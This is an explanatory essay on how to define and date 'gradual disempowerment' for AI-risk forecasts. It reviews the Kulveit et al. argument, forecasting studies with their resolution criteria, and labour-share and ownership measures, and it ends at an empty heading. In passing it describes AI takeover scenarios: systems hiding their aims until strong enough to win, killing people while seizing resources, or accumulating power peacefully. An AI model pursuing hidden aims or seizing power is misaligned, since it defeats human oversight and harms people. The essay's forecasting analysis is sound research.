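# Defining and dating gradual disempowerment for probability estimates

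## What gradual disempowerment is, and what a probability of it requires

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society that builds up as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. It can happen without a coordinated seizure of power. The term comes from a paper that six researchers posted in January 2025. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) restated the argument for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, and the general press has since covered the idea, for instance in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026). People who study AI risk also estimate the probability of gradual disempowerment. Such an estimate requires an event that someone can check and a date by which it must happen, but a slow process has no built-in event or date.

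### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, despite wars and pollution, partly because they cannot run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and most customers live on wages. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a population can force its rulers to bargain by withholding its work or consent. Culture also depends on people, and beliefs that impoverished or killed their followers have tended to die out with them. Elections and consumer choice also constrain institutions, but on their account these have worked as well as they have because human participation was necessary anyway.

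AI weakens that need. Once machines do a job better or more cheaply, an employer who keeps people on loses business to one who does not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI gives it new ways to influence what they think and do. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from a careers-advice organisation, describes a possible sequence of events. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, who then copy it. Politicians take on AI advisers and win elections. Up to this point, the adopters have only gained. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls because the systems' strategy was better. Officials find that they no longer understand the software behind public services well enough to change it. Signs that the arrangement is drifting away from what is good for people appear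 only after that.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the profit on influencing legislators and public opinion, so pressure in the economy will spread to the state and to culture. If so, people can't rely on one institution to counteract another, for example by voting for the state to protect human jobs.

The older picture of AI risk is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against the wishes of the people who built or used them. Usually, the system is imagined as hiding its aims until it is strong enough to win. Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system does what its owner tells it to, because people hand over control piece by piece for reasons that look good at the time. It is therefore a structural risk, which arises from competition and institutions rather than from a single misaligned system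 or malicious user. This matters for forecasting because a slow transfer of control, unlike an abrupt takeover, does not happen on a particular date.

Gradual disempowerment and takeover can also overlap. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, by one of the paper's co-authors, places them on a two-dimensional spectrum, with cases in the middle where people lose control through recklessness or negligence. That co-author thinks competition will probably drive a gradual handover and a careless race towards superintelligence at the same time, until the race produces a rogue system. In a forum discussion of the paper, *gradual disempowerment*, one of the authors conceded that the paper leaves the relationship between gradual disempowerment and takeover largely unexplained, and added that gradual disempowerment matters in good part because it makes takeover more likely.

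Several critics accept much of the mechanism but dispute the outcome. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* grants that people will stop earning wages and that most of them may lose influence, but argues that somebody will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, or earn only subsistence wages because copies are cheap to make, most income goes to human owners. If they earn more than that, governments can tax it. Those owners, and the heads of governments and leading AI companies, could ask a truthful AI adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they would have every reason to act on the answer. On this view, the process leaves a few people in charge of everything, unless the AI systems are misaligned (pursuing aims their makers did not intend). Because the change is slow, people would also have time to study it and respond.

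Defenders of the paper reply, in the forum discussion, that leaders have less freedom than this assumes. They argue that chief executives and prime ministers already serve the institutions they head, and that an organisation that takes hours or weeks to let humans deliberate will lose to one whose AI systems decide in seconds. The disagreement is mainly about how much competition constrains leaders, which can't yet be tested because no economy has run without human labour.

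Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops in which each loss of human influence makes the next more likely. Their argument leaves out the loops that would slow the process down: political mobilisation, open conflict and the ordinary human tendency to push back. Jedlička expects the path to branch and sometimes reverse. If that is right, human influence could fall and then recover, so anyone who estimates the probability of its loss has to say whether a temporary fall counts.

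### From an argument to a forecast

Kulveit and colleagues describe the outcome as an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the systems that society depends on, and as the "permanent" disempowerment of humanity. Both expressions concern whether people could ever undo the loss, but neither specifies how much influence must be lost or by what year. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking human and AI influence in the economy, politics and culture, but they name no level at which humanity would count as disempowered. That is reasonable for a warning about a mechanism, but a forecast needs a threshold and a date.

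A probability of gradual disempowerment requires an outcome definition, resolution criteria and a time window. The outcome definition states what must happen for the forecast to count as having come true. The resolution criteria are the written rules by which someone later decides whether it did happen, including which statistics or judges to consult and what to do if the statistics no longer exist. The time window is the period within which the outcome must occur. If *T* is the date on which the defined outcome occurs (infinite if it never does) and *t* is the end of the window, the forecast is the probability that *T* ≤ *t*. Changing the definition, and so *T*, or the window, and so *t*, can change the probability a lot even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same.

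Forecasters also need these things to learn from their mistakes. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is set at 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, and lower is better. Without resolution criteria, the result can't be set at 1 or 0, so the score can't be calculated. One participant in the forum discussion of the paper gave a probability of "40%-ish" for something close to gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and loss of democracy. This clearly expresses worry, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it combines outcomes that could occur separately and has no closing year.

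Later work has not supplied the missing definition. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that the concept still needs "a formal framework that clearly defines it". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", the point beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer rebuild lost human capacity, but leaves its level to future research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but cautions that the scale is neither calibrated nor "a universal threshold". About a year after the original paper, the co-author who listed ten ways of thinking about it found "still a lot of confusion" over what the term means, and admitted to sharing some of it, partly because the paper introduces the concept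 and argues for its likelihood at the same time.

*Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, a short forum post, warns that writers often use the term for any future in which humans lose power slowly, while many readers take it to mean the much narrower mechanism in the paper. People may then believe they agree about a risk when they have different ones in mind, and an average of their probabilities would combine estimates of different risks.

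Researchers also use "disempowerment" for effects on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) concerns individual users, who may come away from AI with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not authentically their own. It considers the disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues to be more permanent, structural and pervasive. Figures on how much people use AI are not enough to establish disempowerment either. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes, people who have AI write all of their code have not necessarily lost power in any important sense.

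Views differ on how slow a loss of power must be to count as gradual. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes "gradual" as relative to the standard takeover story, so it need not mean many years. In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader took it to imply that humans would have to stay involved for many decades at least, and another answered that continuous progress in aligning AI might still take only months or years. A commenter replying to the post on tabooing the term gave two hypothetical misunderstandings to show that people can always ask for one more clarification. In one, the writer thinks five years is enough and the reader assumes more than ten. In the other, the writer means a significant loss of power and the reader assumes a complete one. Nobody in that exchange defended either number of years.

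Speed matters to the argument itself as well as to the word "gradual". One author said in the same discussion that the argument concerns a sustained period of technological unemployment, and that evidence of faster change would be a good objection to its plausibility. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a loss of influence that took two years would count. The simplest solution is to leave speed out of the outcome definition and specify only the time window, although this would count some quick losses that the paper was not about.

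The starting point is unclear too. The co-author who gave the ten descriptions says one could argue that the process is already under way, through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, and finds it hard to say how far back to go. Any definition based on a fall in human influence needs a baseline year.

"Complete" leaves unclear how much control must be lost and who must lose it. A critic in the forum discussion was "unsure at what point" the effects in the paper amount to human disempowerment rather than a concentration of power. If a few hundred people kept full command of the world's AI systems and everyone else had no say, the forecast "most people will lose control" would be true, but "humanity will lose control" would be false.

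### One history, four dates

Suppose a single number, the human share of control, measured all the influence people have over society. No such measure exists, but assuming one sets aside problems of measurement. The share is 100% in 2030, 50% in 2050 and 10% in 2080. In 2060 it becomes impossible to restore the lost control, whether or not anyone notices. In 2120 the human population begins to collapse.

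| Outcome definition | Date in the invented history | Has it occurred by the end of 2070? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have lost half of their control | 2050 | Yes |
| Humans can no longer regain control | 2060 | Yes |
| Humans have lost nine-tenths of their control | 2080 | No |
| The human population has begun to collapse | 2120 | No |

The first and last dates are 70 years apart. A forecaster who knew this history in advance would give the first two outcomes a 100% probability by the end of 2070 and the other two 0%. Four forecasters who all knew it, but each used a different row, would seem to disagree as much as possible.

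The point of no return, after which people can no longer restore their influence, falls in 2060. If their share of control declines at a steady rate between 2050 and 2080, they still hold about 37% of it then, which is not a striking level. An outcome definition with a 10% threshold is met in 2080, twenty years after the last chance to act. A 50% threshold is met too early, in 2050, when people can still reverse the loss. In a slightly different history, of the kind Jedlička expects, they would reverse it, and the forecast would still count as correct.

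Which of the four dates marks a catastrophe depends on what "catastrophe" means. Writers on AI risk usually mean an existential catastrophe, a term they take from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including cases where a small remnant of that potential survives. Extinction is one form. Ord's other forms are a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes, which could be one that nobody wants but that people cannot coordinate to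 change. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could end in something close to that last kind of dystopia.

By this standard, the catastrophe in the invented history comes in 2060, sixty years before the population starts to collapse, if the future that people can no longer change is a bad one. 80,000 Hours lists the objection that losing control might turn out to be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives, because people could flourish in a society run by benevolent AI systems, or humanity could choose to leave the future to successors it thinks worthy. The critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Permanent loss of control and existential catastrophe are therefore different outcomes and need separate probabilities. Someone who gives the first a 30% chance by 2100, and thinks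 half of such futures would destroy humanity's potential, should put the probability of existential catastrophe by this route at 15%.

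## Counting only extinction or collapse

The last event in the invented history, the collapse of the human population, is the easiest to check. Statistical offices already count people and estimate economic output. A forecaster can therefore leave control out of the outcome definition and ask only whether AI will kill nearly everyone or permanently ruin the world economy. The Forecasting Research Institute took this approach in a 2023 study of disagreement about AI risk.

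### Why count people and output

People who disagree about AI also disagree about who is qualified to judge it, and this is the best argument for counting only extinction or collapse. In the 2023 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked participants to suppose that by 2030 at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates of the danger. The median participant among those worried about AI would then have cut the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 6%. Of the nine sceptics who answered, seven would not have changed their forecast. Participants were also asked whether AI models would tend to pursue sub-goals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any aim. One participant called the resulting forecast "essentially meaningless" because it depended so heavily on who would be judging.

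Counting the people still alive requires much less trust. People who disagree about much else will agree that a population of 900,000 is below a million. If they give different probabilities for the population falling below a million, they disagree about what will happen rather than what the words mean. Counting also avoids most of the argument over whether losing control would be bad, because few people would call extinction good.

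### The 2023 study

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all taken part in its 2022 forecasting tournament, where they put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and two were experts in fields related to the risks. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to give a probability above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

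The project lasted eight weeks. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other group. In these calls, each person summarised the other's view, and the two then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could state the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining disagreement.

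The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At least one of the following had to happen:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

These thresholds are extremely low. In 2022, world output was about $100 trillion and the population was about 8 billion, so output would have to fall by about 99%, or the population to about 1/8,000 of its size.

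The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. Final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group, so the two ranges did not overlap. Since everyone had the same definition, different ideas of what counts as a catastrophe can't explain much of this gap.

The medians come from two small groups that the institute chose because they disagreed, so they are weak evidence of what experts or forecasters in general believe. They are also more than three years old. OpenAI had only just released GPT-4 at the time, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the attention that AI risk was starting to get from policymakers and the public. AI has already advanced faster than some forecasters of that period expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters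 expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Rosenberg and colleagues also caution that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

A weakness of this definition is that a forecast can fall even when the forecaster has not become more confident that humans will stay in charge. For example, one concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", because they had become less confident that losing control would lead to extinction or collapse.

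### Other ways of counting

The 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, used two simpler outcomes, neither of which had to last for a million years. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

As a check on its main question, the 2023 study also asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's newest survey of AI risk, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, returned to a 10% threshold. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate forecasts for slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

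| Survey | Outcome caused by AI | Median forecasts by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | At least 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters 2.13%, experts 12% |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction, or a population below 5,000 | Superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% |
| 2023 study | More than 60% of people die within five years | Sceptics 1%, concerned group 32% |
| 2023 study | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned group 20% |
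| 2026 survey | More than 10% of people die within five years | Experts 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

Even among countable outcomes, the choice of threshold changes the estimates a great deal. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe was almost six times their median for extinction. For the experts, the ratio was four to one. In the 2023 study, the sceptics thought mass death about eight times as likely as the main outcome, while the concerned group thought it only 1.6 times as likely. The sceptics' arguments explain the difference. Many said that killing everyone is very hard because people live in so many remote places. Several concerned participants thought that an AI able to kill most people would probably go on to kill the rest, because survivors might threaten it or use resources it wanted.

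The ratio between the two groups' medians therefore falls from about 170 on the main question to 32 on the question about 60% of humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a few people would survive, which seems right. But the sceptics' number on the main question is very low partly because the last survivors would be hard to reach. That difficulty doesn't affect whether humans keep control, since people in remote places could survive without having any say in how the world is run.

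In 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. In the same survey, experts gave a 62% probability by 2050 to a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave it 70%, although in 2022 they were far less worried than experts about AI catastrophe. The comparison is loose because the panels and dates differ, but it suggests that people who are sceptical about one outcome are not necessarily sceptical about others.

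Even when a forecast counts only deaths, someone has to judge whether AI caused them. If automated weapons made a war worse, for example, two honest judges could agree on the number of dead but disagree on whether the forecast had come true. The 2023 study tried to deal with this by defining "cause" in its resolution criteria. Forecasters in the 2026 survey disagreed about how far AI can be separated from other causes. Some argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others thought that other dangers would remain substantial. On the median expert's figures, AI accounts for about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Judging whether AI was the cause would be harder for a slow decline, where AI would be one influence among many over several decades.

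### The outcome that the researchers left out

The researchers explained in a forum discussion of the study that they had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's. They interviewed experts and went through several rounds of discussion, but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or, especially, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They settled on extinction and collapse because their advisers from the concerned side thought these would cover enough of what mattered.

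Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that these outcomes cover only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He saw no reason why a takeover would usually shrink the economy or leave so few people alive. He expected that, by default, AI would make the economy grow enormously and whoever was in power would keep some humans alive.

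In one of his scenarios, AI systems gain legal rights after a negotiation and compete peacefully in the economy. They respect ordinary property but not broader claims, such as that space belongs to all of humanity. Through their work, they gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power without ever killing large numbers of people. Output never comes near the $1 trillion threshold, and the population could keep growing. Greenblatt still counts this as an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost nearly all its long-term potential, although he accepts that others may not find it so bad if everyone now living has a full and comfortable life.

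This scenario is very close to gradual disempowerment, since people lose their position only because AI systems earn more than they do. In another of his scenarios, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while taking over, then leave the survivors a tiny fraction of all resources, perhaps a billionth. In an economy that has spread far beyond Earth, even that share could support a very large population. The main question would resolve as "no" in both cases.

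Greenblatt's "quarter" is a personal estimate and can't be used to convert other people's forecasts. Multiplying the concerned group's median of 20% by four would give an 80% probability of existential catastrophe from AI takeover, and multiplying its highest forecast, 55%, would give 220%. Most of the group evidently expected a larger share of takeovers to end in mass death than he did. The researchers made a similar point in their reply, noting that the concerned participants gave high probabilities both to the main outcome and to the death of 60% of humanity, so the definition seemed to include much of what this group feared.

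The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. For at least one of these by 2100, the concerned group's median was 35% and the sceptics' 7.6%. The ratio between the groups is less than five, compared with about 170 for extinction or collapse, so much of the original gap depended on how extreme the outcome had to be. The wider set still leaves out Greenblatt's peaceful scenario, because people who were comfortable but had no influence might report being very satisfied with their lives.

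The researchers largely agreed with Greenblatt on the central point. They had included a question about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, but called it "highly imperfect" and accepted that the main thing to define was AI control of resources and power. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He added that the question should exclude AI successors that humans had deliberately chosen and would still endorse afterwards, and regretted that the wording had to be so complicated. The researchers said they would consider his suggestions for future questions about takeover. Three years after the study, the institute's 2026 question on AI catastrophe is still based on the number of deaths. The same survey also asks how many large economies will be under authoritarian government by 2040, but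 that is a separate forecast about power passing to human rulers.

### Checking the result in 2100

The million-year clause makes sense as part of a definition because, without it, a terrible century followed by a full recovery would count as an existential catastrophe. But the clause undermines the main reason for counting, which is that someone can check the result. If 800,000 people are alive at the start of 2100, they can count themselves, but no one can know until about the year 1,002,100 whether the population has stayed below a million.

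If population and output are both above their thresholds in 2100, the forecast resolves as "no". If either is below its threshold but humanity survives, nobody can resolve the forecast for a million years. If humanity is extinct, the answer is "yes", but nobody is left to record it. In practice, then, people can only ever score forecasts against a "no". A forecast of 0.12% would get a Brier score of about 0.000001 and a forecast of 20% would get 0.04, where lower is better. The sceptics' forecast therefore scores better whenever anyone can compare the two, whether or not 0.12% was a reasonable estimate.

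The institute's researchers knew about this difficulty before they ran either project. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". For questions about years after 2030, the institute's 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. This produces a score straight away, but someone can predict other forecasters' answers well and still be wrong about the future. The participants who were best at it also tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Nobody yet knows whether people who are good at this task are also more accurate over many decades.

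The definition is still useful because it gave the 22 participants a shared understanding of the event they were discussing, which most arguments about AI risk lack. Checking forecasts requires something else, such as the questions for 2030 that the participants worked out together.

A more basic problem for gradual disempowerment is that a rich humanity with no power counts as safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as three separate endpoints, and notes that the last could come about "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought that humans and AI might develop together and gradually merge, in a way that did not fit the questions' resolution criteria either.

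World output is a particularly poor guide here because it includes everything that AI systems produce. If companies replace workers with AI, output will probably rise while people lose their influence. The economy then moves further from the $1 trillion threshold while the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues warn about is happening.

In the invented history, the institute's main question would resolve as "no" in 2100, forty years after the point of no return. The sceptics would get an almost perfect score, and the population decline that might have changed the answer would start twenty years too late to count.

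Forecasts of extinction or collapse set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of gradual disempowerment. Someone can, without contradiction, give collapse a 1% chance and a permanent loss of control 50%. Someone else who expects a sudden and deadly takeover might give extinction 20% and think that gradual disempowerment will hardly have time to begin. The medians of 0.12% and 20% concern survival. A forecast of gradual disempowerment needs a quantity that falls when people lose influence, even while the world gets richer.

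## Thresholds on the human share of the economy

People's share of the economy can fall while total output rises. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 and total wages grow from 55 to 60, workers earn slightly more, but their share drops from 55% to 6%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people stay rich in absolute terms but lose influence over what the economy does. They call the more extreme case absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is still rich.

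Shares are also practical for forecasting because they usually move in small steps, statistical offices publish some of them every quarter, and a forecaster can set a threshold anywhere between 0% and 100%. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking five quantities, of which only the labour share is an established statistic. The other four are a separate AI share of gross domestic product (GDP), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.

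### The labour share

The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to people for their work, in benefits as well as wages. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates it every quarter for nonfarm businesses, in a series that goes back to 1947. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and was still 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Its most recent record low was 52.8%, in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

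Other series give different levels. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that workers received less than half of gross domestic income in pay and benefits, according to the US Commerce Department. Kulveit and colleagues, using an international database, put labour's share at about 60% of US GDP. The resolution criteria for a forecast that the labour share will fall below 50% therefore have to name the series, because the share has already fallen below 50% on the Commerce Department's figures but is well above it on the database's.

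A fall in the share may also have little to do with AI. The Bureau's figure has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the decline since 2000 came before today's AI systems existed. S&P Global (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the fall since the pandemic resembles those in earlier recessions. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that housing and price markups account for much of the measured rise in capital's share. Under an outcome definition that mentions only the labour share, a housing boom could therefore count as progress towards disempowerment.

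Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, wrote a resolvable question about the labour share in the US nonfarm business sector at the beginning of 2030 and of 2050. They defined the term, gave a past value for comparison and named Bureau of Labor Statistics data as the source for the answer. They told forecasters to enter 0% if human economic activity had ceased. A question about disempowerment would also need a threshold, a rule to keep a brief dip from counting, and figures from more countries. It could ask, for example, whether the share will average less than 10% over four consecutive quarters before the end of 2100.

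Economists who took part in the survey gave these median forecasts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Labour share in 2030 | Labour share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 54.3% | 50% |
| Slow | 55% | 52% |
| Moderate | 54% | 50% |
| Rapid | 52% | 45% |

Even AI experts expected workers to keep 40% of income in 2050 if progress is rapid, two decades after AI would have overtaken people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues compare these forecasts with a 2025 baseline of about 55.5%. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to 52.8%, already below the economists' median forecast for 2030. It may recover, but an ordinary fluctuation could push it across a threshold this close to the present level.

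The survey asked forecasters only for their median in each scenario. The economists' 50% for 2050 means, roughly, that a typical economist thought a labour share below 50% was as likely as not. That figure isn't enough to infer what probability they would give to a share below 10%.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes faster declines. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios. They stop at 2030, largely because the paper leaves out advances in robotics.

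### What happens after full automation

In standard growth models, firms can always build more machines, so in the long run capital earns its usual return and the gains from new technology go to workers as higher wages. Korinek and colleagues expect the labour share to fall by 2030 because the economy can't add capital that quickly. The long-run argument may fail if machines can do everything workers do.

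Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines that case. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and computing power that grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production, and supplementary if it can, as with hospitality. He shows that firms eventually automate all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

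From then on, people and computers no longer depend on each other to produce things. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save, so their share of output is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). Since *H* has a ceiling and *Q* doesn't, the labour share converges to zero. With supplementary work the formula is more complicated, but this fraction is still an upper limit on the labour share.

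In this model, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI, but nearly all the growth goes to the owners of the computers. Wages can also rise while the labour share falls in today's economy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. A low labour share is therefore weak evidence that people are poor, though they may have much less bargaining power.

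Restrepo's result is a limit with no date, but his figures allow a rough calculation of when the labour share would have to be below 10%. He puts the computing power equivalent to one person at between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and that of all existing computers at about 10<sup>21</sup>. For 8 billion people, *H* is between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and *Q* has to be nine times as large. Computing power would have to grow by a factor of between 72,000 and 72 million. At its pace between 1980 and 2007, a thousandfold increase in 27 years, this would take about 44 to 71 years. Uncertainty about the computing power needed to replace a person alone moves the date by almost three decades. The calculation also assumes that AGI exists by then.

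The labour share might not fall smoothly. Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if computing power limits automation. If the limit is instead knowing how to automate a task, firms automate it as soon as they learn how, and wages can jump up or down. The share could then cross a threshold with little warning.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question several of these assumptions. Audiences value athletes partly for being human, so computers may be unable to replace them at any price. Rare earth minerals and other scarce inputs could hold back growth even with AGI. Automation might also remain too expensive; the paper cites an analysis of computer-vision tasks in which employing people stayed cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

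A single task that machines can't do would change the result. In the model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), output requires both cognitive and physical work, combined as

*Y* = *A* × *C*<sup>1−β</sup> × *P*<sup>β</sup>,

where *C* is cognitive work, *P* is physical work and β is between 0 and 1. If computers take over the cognitive work but people must still do an essential physical task, the labour share converges to β. With β at 0.2 it stays at 20% however much computing power the economy has, and a 10% threshold is never met.

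Other models also make the result conditional. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share only if firms can replace people with AI so easily that they spend a larger part of their budget on AI as it becomes more plentiful. Otherwise the share rises or stays the same. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income collapses near full automation if AI shrinks the set of tasks that need people faster than it raises what people can produce in the tasks that still need them.

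A forum post, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, argues that the labour share will hold up because workers have received 50% to 60% of output for at least 200 years. That record covers many waves of automation, so it deserves some weight. But people remained necessary for most work throughout those waves, and Restrepo assumes this will change. The models differ mainly on whether some essential work will always need people, which no past economy can be used to test.

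### Who owns the capital

People also receive income from property. Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 10%. Workers receive 10 and the owners of capital receive 90. If humans own 95% of the capital, they get 85.5 of that, for a total of 95.5. If they own 40%, they get 36, for a total of 46. In general, when ℓ is the labour share and *k* is the fraction of capital that humans own, their share of income before taxes and transfers is

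ℓ + (1 − ℓ)*k*.

| Labour share | Human income if humans own 95% of capital | Human income if humans own 40% of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 52.8% | 97.6 | 71.7 |
| 10% | 95.5 | 46 |
| 0% | 95 | 40 |

When the labour share is above half, humans receive most of the income even if they own no capital. As it approaches zero, their income depends almost entirely on how much capital they own. A threshold on the labour share alone would treat the two cases in the middle row as the same, although humans receive more than twice as much in one as in the other.

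Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately, but this measure has the same weakness. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually comes from computing power, but people could own every computer.

Wealth statistics can't yet fill this gap because they describe how wealth is divided among people. Karger and colleagues, for example, asked what fraction of US household wealth the richest 10% of households would own. It was 71.2% in 2023, and economists' median forecast for 2050 was 75%, or 80% with rapid AI progress. This fraction would be the same whether households owned nearly all of the economy or only a small part of it. AI systems generally can't legally own property, so the human share of wealth is close to 100% almost by definition.

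Resolving a question about ownership would require tracing assets through companies and trusts to their final beneficiaries. The question could be whether, by the end of 2100, assets with no human beneficiary will make up more than half of the world's wealth. The rules would have to say how to treat charities, governments and companies that own themselves. Kulveit and colleagues mention self-ownership as a possibility for AI systems.

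Redistribution makes ownership harder to interpret. Restrepo suggests that governments could pay everyone a universal income or treat computing power as a public resource and share out its returns. People who owned little could still receive a large income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make them dependent on the state.

Ownership may also give people less control when AI manages the assets. An owner has a right to the returns, and usually a right to decide how the property is used or to replace the manager. AI management could leave the returns untouched while making the other rights hard to use. If markets move too fast for people to follow, an owner who overrules the AI may lose money. An owner who can't tell a good manager from a bad one gains little from the right to replace one. Under these conditions, humans could own 95% of the capital and have almost no say in how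 it is used.

Humans who own 95% of all capital might not keep that share. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares humans to England's landed aristocracy. The aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. If human-owned capital grew by 5% a year and other capital by 15%, humans who started with 95% of all capital would hold 40% after about 37 years, even if nobody took anything from them. These growth rates are invented, but the example shows that a high human share of wealth today is not a reliable guide to the share several decades later.

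### Who directs the spending

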